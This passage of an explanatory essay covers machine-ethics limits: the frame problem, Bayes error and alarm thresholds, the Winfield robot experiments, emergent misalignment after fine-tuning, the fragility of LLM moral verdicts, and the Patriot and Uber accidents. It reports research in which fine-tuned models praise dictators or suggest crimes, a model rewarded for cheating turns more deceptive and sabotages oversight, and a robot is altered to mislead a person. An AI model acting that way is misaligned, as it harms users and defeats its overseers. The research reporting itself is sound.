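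They then extended the choosing program slightly and tested it alone, without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a collision or a person falling into the hole, for a total of 65,536 cases. In every case, the program selected an action that it predicted would leave a person in the hole only when all the other actions would have done so too. No amount of ordinary laboratory testing could establish this so firmly. But the grid had shown that people can still come to harm when a program follows its makers' priorities exactly.

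The proof about choices also depends on the robot's predictions. If its simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge, she falls even though the proof still holds. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of such results as assumption and guarantee. The system guarantees certain behaviour as long as certain conditions hold, and the guarantee can lapse when they do not. In one of the case studies, on a robot arm for capturing space debris, hardware trials revealed gaps in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

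A proof that an agent follows its rules also leaves the rules themselves untested. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes earlier work by Dennis and others as proving that an agent picks the most ethical plan according to a *specified* policy. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that one such system reasoned about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, because its designers assumed its ordinary behaviour was already ethical.

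The policy can be wrong in ways that the people who write it do not notice. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. They had given it the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. They had also assigned a value of +10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lighting uses electricity. The occupants needed the lights to find their way out, so the lights were a means to the evacuation. The principle therefore ruled out the evacuation, although saving the occupants was worth far more than the electricity.

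The program applied the principle as written, so the code contained no mistake. Dennis and Fisher say that they had not fully grasped the principle's conditions, and that many people asked to approve the rules might also have missed the problem. They conclude that designers have to check both that a program follows its rules and that the rules give the right answer in clear cases. The second check can only cover cases that somebody has thought of.

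### The frame problem

The smart home lacked the common-sense knowledge that nobody should worry about the electricity bill during a fire. Supplying such knowledge has long been difficult in artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one part of the difficulty, the *frame problem*. Suppose the night robot pushes a chair aside to reach the woman on the floor. A program that reasons by strict logic cannot infer that the door is still open unless someone has stated that pushing a chair does not close doors. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, someone might have to write up to 100,000 such statements.

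Logicians have since found compact solutions, mostly versions of a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of how an agent can tell what is relevant without going through everything it knows. The rule does not solve that problem. If there was a glass of water on the chair, the robot may have just made the floor slippery for the nurse. The robot would never reach the woman if it traced every consequence of every movement, so it has to ignore most consequences, and it will occasionally ignore one that matters.

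Nobody has proved that this broader problem is unsolvable. Programs that learn from large amounts of text and pictures pick up much everyday knowledge without anyone writing it down for them. This helps a good deal, but it does not guarantee that they will use the right knowledge at the right moment. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, call background knowledge a "notoriously elusive" problem. They borrow the example of an agent that is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. A designer might never think to mention this choice because it is no dilemma for a person. Pavaloiu and Kose (2017), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, warn that engineers often overlook the most basic common-sense guidelines.

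### Why rules and examples may not be enough

Even a robot that had all the relevant facts would still need to know how they bear on what it should do. Some Aristotelian philosophers deny that any set of rules could specify this, a view known as the *uncodifiability* of morality. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, applies their arguments to machines. He quotes John McDowell's claim that, however carefully a code is written, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

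Graff gives the example of a care robot that must decide whether to tell a patient's family that he is refusing his medicine. The right choice depends on whether the patient can decide for himself and on whether his family is overbearing, and relationships differ in more ways than a list can cover. If a designer wrote a rule that referred to "appropriately concerned" families, the robot would need further rules for recognising appropriate concern from a tone of voice or the frequency of visits.

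This argument rests on examples and proves less than the halting theorem does. It makes plausible the claim that every manageable list of rules will give a wrong answer somewhere, but it does not show how often. It also does not show that moral judgement cannot be computed. A good nurse's judgement depends on a finite brain, so there may be a procedure behind it, even if no one could write it down.

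That suggests training a machine on examples instead. This faces a stricter logical difficulty, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples and disagree about new cases. Graff imagines a robot that learns to stop a forgetful patient from buying food containing gluten, which would make him ill. The robot may have learned only to object to anything that looks like bread. It makes no mistakes until a shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, and then it interferes with his choices for no good reason.

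Graff accepts that more training examples help, but gives two reasons why they help less in ethics than in recognising pictures. It is hard to put everything relevant to a moral decision into an example, including the memories that two people share, and society keeps changing in ways that old examples do not cover. He may underrate what larger and more varied training can achieve, but the gluten-free loaf would be a problem for any robot trained only on examples from before such loaves existed.

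Restricted tasks need less knowledge. Graff thinks rule-based machines could work where people can list nearly all the relevant features in advance and say exactly how each counts. He suggests disaster triage, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees, partly because people want those decisions to be impersonal. According to Farrell and colleagues, most autonomous systems in use already operate in bounded settings, often deliberately.

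But a domain can look more restricted than it is. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly after innocent mistakes in their paperwork. Graff reports that some journalists and members of parliament partly blamed reliance on general checklists and algorithms, which left officials too little freedom to consider individual cases.

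### Ambiguous input and Bayes error

A robot with faultless code and excellent judgement can still make mistakes when two different situations produce the same camera image. Suppose its camera records the same dim image of a shape on the floor 1,000 times. The shape is a heap of bedding 900 times and a person 100 times. The robot makes the fewest mistakes by answering "bedding" every time, but it is still wrong 100 times. No program could do better on average, because nothing in the image distinguishes the two cases.

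Statisticians call the error that remains under the best possible rule the *Bayes error*. For each input *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a person is on the floor. The best rule gives the more likely answer, so its probability of error is the smaller of *p*(*x*) and 1 − *p*(*x*). The Bayes error is the average of this probability over all the inputs the robot receives. It is zero only if the input practically always determines whether a person is there. For real cameras nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so it is hard to separate a detector's Bayes error from the error that better training could remove.

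This calculation gives both mistakes equal weight, although they are not equally bad. A detector might examine 10,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a person in danger. If its sensitivity (the share of real dangers it detects) is 99 per cent, it finds 99 of the people and misses 1. If its specificity (the share of harmless scenes it correctly passes over) is 95 per cent, it also raises false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 harmless scenes, so five of every six alarms are false.

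The detector makes 496 errors, a rate of about 5 per cent. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would make only 100 errors, a rate of 1 per cent, but it would miss every fall. Counting errors alone therefore makes the broken detector look better than the working one.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below describes the detector just discussed, and the other two rows are invented examples of what might happen if its owner moved the threshold.

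| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 99% | 10 | 99 |
| Middle | 99% | 95% | 1 | 495 |
| Low | 99.9% | 80% | 0.1 on average | 1,980 |

The best of these thresholds depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one person. The high threshold does the least harm if the answer is ten, the middle one if it is a hundred, and the low one if it is two thousand. The camera cannot supply this number. False alarms can also harm people, since each one may wake a frail resident or call a nurse away from somebody who needs her, and staff who find that most alarms are false may start to respond more slowly. Choosing the threshold is therefore a moral decision, as it was for the night robot, even if the manual lists it as a technical setting.

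### Which limits also bind people

A person and a robot with the same ambiguous or incomplete information would be equally stuck. Englert and colleagues lead up to their undecidable case with three simpler dilemmas, which they say limit "any agent, human or otherwise". In the first, a runaway trolley will hurt somebody whichever way it goes. In the second, you could shoot a villain to stop her diverting the trolley towards some workers, but you do not know that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but you do not know that rust has jammed the switch, so shooting her would injure her for nothing.

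They rarely have the same information, though. A nurse in the doorway may hear a groan that the camera cannot register, while a heat sensor may detect a body she cannot see in the dark. Each has a different Bayes error, and either could reduce it by going closer. The nurse also has, in effect, a threshold for checking odd shapes. Checking all of them will wake a lot of people, but if she checks only the obvious ones she will eventually miss somebody. Nobody chose her threshold and she probably could not state it, which makes it harder to correct.

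Whether the halting problem limits people is disputed. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about a human guard in their railway example. If human thought is a form of computation, the theorem applies to it. Even if it is not, there is no evidence that anyone can correctly judge every possible program. In practice, a guard reading a million lines of code would get tired and miss something well before the theorem became relevant. A model checker also cannot be used to verify a person's behaviour.

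People also learn from a limited number of examples, which logically fit any number of rules. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Graff says that we usually extend these examples to new cases in the same way because we share a biology and an upbringing. This explains why a child who learns not to hit her brother does not conclude that hitting cousins is fine. But it does not protect against a mistake the whole community makes.

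Graff accepts that people are often morally insensitive and have biases that machines might avoid, but he thinks the important difference is that people can correct one another. We can ask someone to imagine being in the patient's place, and her reply gives us some idea of whether she has understood. With a machine, he says, we can only add a rule or retrain it, without knowing whether it has grasped the point. Language models weaken this contrast, since people can explain a mistake to them and receive a sensible reply. It is uncertain how well such a reply predicts what the model will do next time. The same doubt applies to people, but we have much more experience of judging their sincerity.

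### Two meanings of "irreducible"

An "irreducible" risk of error may be one that nobody can eliminate or one that nobody can reduce at all. The limits on code and knowledge support only the first meaning, and even that needs qualifying for code, because a simple program can be proved to meet its specification, although no general method can verify every program. Even if no list of rules covers every moral case, a longer list may cover more of them, and giving the agent a narrower job may leave fewer cases to cover.

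Bayes error comes closest to the second meaning, because it is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve with a given input. But designers can change the input. Suppose the nursing home adds a pressure mat to the detector with the middle threshold, and calls a nurse only when both raise an alarm. If the mat has a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and its errors are independent of the camera's, the pair will miss about 2 people in the 10,000 scenes and raise about 50 false alarms. The high threshold alone missed 10 people and raised 99 false alarms, so adding the mat reduces both kinds of error, though it costs money and eliminates neither.

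Confusing the two meanings could give people an excuse. Englert and colleagues worry that a government whose autonomous weapon had killed unlawfully might cite the halting problem and call the killing "provably unavoidable". The theorem would not support that defence. It implies that any general procedure for judging programs must fail on some of them, but not that this killing was one of those failures or that a more careful design would have failed to prevent it.

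## Experiments on machines built or trained to act ethically

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one of the first attempts to build a machine that protects people. A small wheeled robot, built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, crossed an arena about two metres wide with a virtual hole in its path. Other robots, standing in for people, could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. The first robot had to reach its goal, avoid the hole and keep the others out of it.

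### The rescue robot

Every half second, a program simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions open to the robot. It estimated the danger of each outcome, both to the robot and to the "human", on a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and his co-authors illustrate the method with four actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
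| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

The robot then selects an action by a rule. If all its options are equally safe for the human, it chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human, which here means risking a collision to block her path. A robot designed only for its own safety would turn left or stand still.

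*On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes tests of a robot near a hole. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one other robot was in danger, it cut across and deflected that robot every time. The team then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. Videos showed that it sometimes saved neither because it set off towards one, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost so much time that both reached the hole.

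The robot made a value error because its design left its priorities incomplete. The program had no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger and no memory of a rescue it had already begun. Each simulation started afresh, which corrected earlier errors of prediction but also let the robot abandon a rescue halfway. Staying with its first choice for a few seconds would probably have prevented most of the 14 failures. The robot had the capability it needed, since there was clearly time to save one of the two people. It also had the knowledge, because an external tracking system supplied everyone's position and the simulation registered both dangers.

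Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, likewise traces the hesitation to the programming, which gave the robot no rule for deciding whom to rescue first. She also doubts that such a robot should be called ethical, partly because it handles only one kind of situation. The robot's programmers had left the rule out on purpose, because they thought ethicists rather than engineers should write it. That is a fair reason in a laboratory, but the omission was not neutral, because hardly anyone would prefer to save nobody, even if people may disagree about whom to save first. A coin toss would have been enough to break the tie. The model of the program that Dennis and colleagues later verified does rank individuals, which is presumably why one of its two simulated people never fell.

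### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two humanoid robots in a game with two buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot played a human who did not know which button was right. The other robot, her assistant, did know, and could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

The assistant's program predicted where both players would end up after each of these five actions. For each player it then calculated a desirability, *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))), where *d* is the player's final distance from the wrong button. The value is about 0.08 for a player standing on the wrong button and more than 0.99 for one a metre away. A single line determined how the program used the two values:

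- In the ethical version, the score of an action was *q* for the human. The assistant pointed out the right button when she headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone.
- In the competitive version, the score was *q* for the assistant. It went to the right button itself, whatever she wanted, and sometimes blocked her way.
- In the aggressive version, the score was *minus q* for the human. The assistant sent her to the wrong button if she was heading for the right one, and did nothing if she was already going wrong.

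Winfield later described the change as less than one line of code. That description fits the aggressive version, which differs from the ethical one by a minus sign.

A machine that protects people by looking ahead must be able to predict what will happen to them and how they will respond. Those predictions are equally useful for harming people. A very small part of the machine's program may determine how it uses the predictions, and changing that part leaves all the machine's other abilities intact.

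Reversing a sign is an ordinary programming mistake, so the same change could happen by accident. Most bugs make a machine stop or behave oddly, but this one would produce a robot that works smoothly towards the wrong end. Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line deliberately, so their experiment shows how much damage such a mistake would do, but not how likely it is. If only one line in a 10,000-line program set its aim, a mistake in a randomly chosen line would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting that one. A reversed aim is also easy to catch, because the assistant would mislead the first player who headed for the right button. But a sign that flipped only under rare conditions, such as when two residents called at once, could go unnoticed through a good deal of testing.

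Vanderelst and Winfield also discuss a more ordinary way to get the same result. If owners can adjust a robot's ethical settings, an owner or a support engineer may choose a bad one by mistake. They would prefer settings that neither can access. This would protect against careless owners, but it would also prevent owners from correcting the manufacturer's mistakes.

### From written rules to learned ones

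Anyone who can read these robots' programs can find the line that sets the aim. Some early systems that learned from examples were almost as easy to inspect. Sharkey describes MedEthEx, which the Andersons and a colleague built to advise health workers whose patients refuse treatment. It learned from cases that people had already judged and produced a rule in words, so a doctor who disagreed with the rule could say exactly why. The rule was that a worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or forgo a great benefit.

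Language models learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. They store what they learn in billions of numbers, so nobody can look up a line of code that makes a model helpful. Developers usually adapt a trained model by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. In this field, a "misaligned" system is one whose behaviour departs from what its makers or users want, often harmfully. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

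Nadaf (2026) summarises the original figures in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. A second model scored the answers out of 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The most informative control used nearly the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment was largely absent after that training, which suggests that the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself.

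### Replications and explanations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect in fields other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded it for bad answers.

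*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies that found the effect in other companies' models, in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It also notes that affected models may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so the effect differs from a *jailbreak*, in which a user gets round a model's refusals. Fine-tuning may not be necessary. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of reckless financial or sporting advice into the prompt and treats Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 as susceptible, although the effect depends on both the content of the examples and how the prompt presents them.

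One important result was not reproduced when Nadaf fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the original data. The insecure code produced misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases and the "security course" version in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the control was, if anything, worse. He found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but not in the model's answers. The claim that purpose matters is therefore less well supported than the claim that narrow training can have broad effects.

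The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad examples makes a nastier one more active. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Adding the pattern to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen before any bad training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training examples, so misaligned answers may have disappeared partly because the fine-tuning had not worked.

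Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that the model loses a stable good character instead of adopting a coherent bad one. After the harmful fine-tuning, their models' self-descriptions became fragmented, and the models' accuracy at recognising their own writing fell to about chance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines the two ideas by proposing that the model shifts towards darker characters and also gets worse at keeping characters apart. The evidence does not yet rule out any of these accounts, and different kinds of training may cause misalignment in different ways.

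### Is it like a bad upbringing?

This resembles Aristotle's bad builders, since bad practice at one task seems to produce something like a bad character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the model acquires a general disposition rather than just a set of separate mistakes. The security-course control also fits this reading, at least in GPT-4o, since a teenager who learns to pick locks from a locksmith presumably learns something different from one who learns it from a burglar.

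The likeness is weaker in timing. An upbringing forms a character over many years, whereas these models had already learned the relevant characters from their vast training text before anyone showed them bad code. Fine-tuning seems more like an adult falling into bad company, or an actor taking a new part. Its effects are also surprisingly easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples.

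People hope that a good upbringing will protect a child from later bad influences. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested something similar in four models that had received different early training. Some were much less prone to misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after each of three harmful fine-tunes. The early stages still have some effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Such a predisposition is perhaps closer to temperament than to education.

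A settled character would not be enough to make a machine act ethically, because somebody still has to decide what the training should aim for. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle to language models, points out that stable dispositions make an agent robust whether it aims at honesty or at domination.

### Missing facts

A model with decent training can still judge badly if it lacks relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that few studies had tested whether models recognise when they need more information before making a moral judgement. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested this for decisions about benefits. The models did reasonably well when the file was complete. When one to four critical facts were missing, almost all the models correctly said that the case could not yet be decided less than 35 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet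 4.5 declared the applicant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68 per cent), although none of the files contained a disqualifying fact. GPT-5.2 did best, with 70 per cent correct when four facts were missing, but it too failed on most of the incomplete files overall.

*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) gives some idea of the mechanism, using medical cases with missing details. Of about 125 errors analysed, 102 came from filling the gap with a plausible value and then deciding as if it were known. Missing information only partly explains these factual errors, since a careful clerk with the same incomplete file would have telephoned the applicant to ask for it.

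### Changed wording

The largest recent test of how wording affects models' moral judgments used personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts and had a separate model rewrite each in 11 ways that kept the central conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them had kept it. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided who was at fault.

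Small changes, such as a different place or time of day, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. The models gave different verdicts on an identical post about 8 per cent of the time, so this is no more than chance variation. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts, from 17.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 30.2 per cent for Qwen. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody in the original version. When the post ended with the man saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

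If the point of view is morally irrelevant, at least one verdict must be wrong in each pair where the verdict changed. At least 12 per cent of the verdicts across the two versions would then be wrong, and we can conclude this without identifying which ones. But the rewritten versions also replaced the forum's question, whether the writer was "the asshole", with the question of who was at fault. Someone can be slightly at fault without being an "asshole", so some of the changes may have been reasonable. The changes were also concentrated in cases where the model had first blamed everyone or no one, and many people would hesitate over those too.

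The format of the prompt affected the models' verdicts as much as the story did. With the posts unchanged, asking for an explanation before the verdict altered 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt altered 22.5 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent.

Other studies suggest that the kind of rewording matters a great deal. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing clinical cases changed under 9 per cent of three leading models' decisions, statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent that changed when the same cases were simply repeated. Reversing the values at stake changed many more, as it should. *Framing Matters* (2026) found that narration that reflected particular values changed decisions about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrase did,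 while more vivid narration made no difference. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of who should receive medical care, moralised wording raised GPT-5-mini's rate of switching patients from 61 to 92 per cent in cases involving race. With neutral wording, however, the effect of race fell from 45 percentage points to 5 when the model judged the two versions of a case independently instead of as a pair.

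Wording can also push a model in the opposite direction from the one intended. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to choose between saving younger and older people, and the model chose the younger group 57 per cent of the time. When the user expressed a preference for saving the older group, it chose the younger group 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the phrasing.

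### What the laboratory figures measure

These experiments are good evidence about causes because they change one thing and keep the rest nearly fixed. If a robot turns aggressive after researchers add a minus sign, the minus sign is the cause. The evidence that training on bad advice caused the damage in GPT-4o is almost as strong, because training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't have that effect.

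How often a machine errs in use also depends on how often it meets each kind of situation. Its overall error rate is the average of its error rates in the different situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The experiments provide only some of those error rates and none of the frequencies. Winfield's robot saved nobody in 42 per cent of the runs with two robots in equal danger. If one rescue in ten were like that, those cases alone would make it fail in about 4 per cent of all rescues, but if only one in 10,000 were, they would make it fail in about one rescue in 24,000. The researchers chose the balanced dilemma because it was hard, and nobody knows how common it would be in a nursing home.

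The figures for emergent misalignment have the same limitation. The same fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 6 per cent on another, and neither set is a sample of what people usually ask. The training data were also unusual, since most of Wang and colleagues' bad examples were synthetic and deliberately wrong. When they fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. When they let a model cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records may have a few bad examples among thousands of good ones, and its risk depends on that proportion and on what its customers ask.

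## Accidents caused by coding mistakes, missing knowledge and sensor failures

Accident investigations and laboratory experiments have roughly opposite strengths. Investigations describe machines in real use and can often trace a fault step by step to the harm it caused. But investigators start from a harm and rarely count the times the same fault hurt nobody, so their reports show how errors happen but not how often. The errors are also hard to assign to either machines or people, because most machine failures in these reports occurred alongside several human ones.

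### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* gives the number of wounded as 97. The Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, traced the failure to a rounding error.

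When the Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The computer then processes only the radar signals from that area, called the *range gate*. If the gate is in the wrong place, the missile passes outside it and the system loses track of it.

The Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second from when the system was switched on. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a tiny remainder. The auditors' figures work out to a loss of just under a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, and the loss grew with each tick.

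| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials said that the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

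The designers had built the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and they expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at a time. The rounding error would have done little harm under those conditions. As with Moor's program that went wrong after 2000, unchanged code failed in new circumstances. This standard example of a coding mistake is therefore partly a case of missing knowledge, because nobody had planned for a battery that stayed in one place for days.

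It seems better to call the machine's part a malfunction with terrible consequences than a moral error, because the computer did not weigh anyone's safety against anything else. At most it was an implicit ethical agent, and even then its error was purely factual, since with an accurate clock it would have kept tracking the missile.

The people involved had more of a choice. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and had released corrected software by 16 February. However, they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch, and they never calculated when the error would make the system useless. The calculation is simple, since a gate that shifts 20 per cent in 8 hours shifts 50 per cent in 20. On 21 February they sent users a message warning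 about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The slow delivery may count as bad luck, because the Army had to arrange transport in the middle of a war. The vague warning was probably not bad luck. The officials meant well, and their mistake about how crews used the system was a factual one, but they could have asked the crews or stated the number. The US commanders' decision not to attach data recorders is harder to judge. They feared that a recorder might shut the system down without warning. Israeli commanders took that risk, and their recordings revealed the fault.

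The rounding error in the clock explains why the battery did not fire, but nobody knows whether its missiles would have stopped the Scud and saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the Army's documents did not support its project manager's claim of success against 70 per cent of Scuds.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

A self-driving car has a better claim than a Patriot battery to be an artificial moral agent, since it must continually act on where people are and what they may do. On the evening of 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crossing at that point. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System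 and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software made of the woman in the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
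| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The radar detected the woman when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip. The problem was how the software predicted movement. It used an object's previous positions and a goal assigned to each type of object. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and started again. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, although the woman walked steadily across the road, the software handled her as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or travelling along a lane.

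The software also had no provision for people who cross the road outside a crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

People throughout Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the road, but nobody had put this into the program. The missing knowledge was not of the elusive kind that makes the frame problem hard. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. By the time of the crash, the test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

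So far the car's error is factual, but its next actions followed from the priorities Uber had programmed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because the company was worried about violent braking at false alarms. This is the detector's trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, and here a missed danger could kill someone. After that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

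Classifying the "bicycle" as a woman on foot at that late stage would have changed nothing, because the same rules would have applied. By the test for telling the two kinds of error apart, a factual error lasting more than four seconds was followed by a value error lasting about one. Uber could argue that it had assigned emergencies to the operator, so the car and operator together had sensible priorities. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable, but it concluded that the braking rules had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

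Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's own system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably somewhat overstates how well the system would have performed.

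The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her failure looks like a value error, because she had been trained and knew what the job required, but used her phone at the wheel against company policy.

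The NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her many chances to learn that the trip was usually uneventful. The company had made this worse. In autumn 2017 it removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed every operator but rarely checked the recordings, even though its few checks over about ten months caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed these failings as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

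### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

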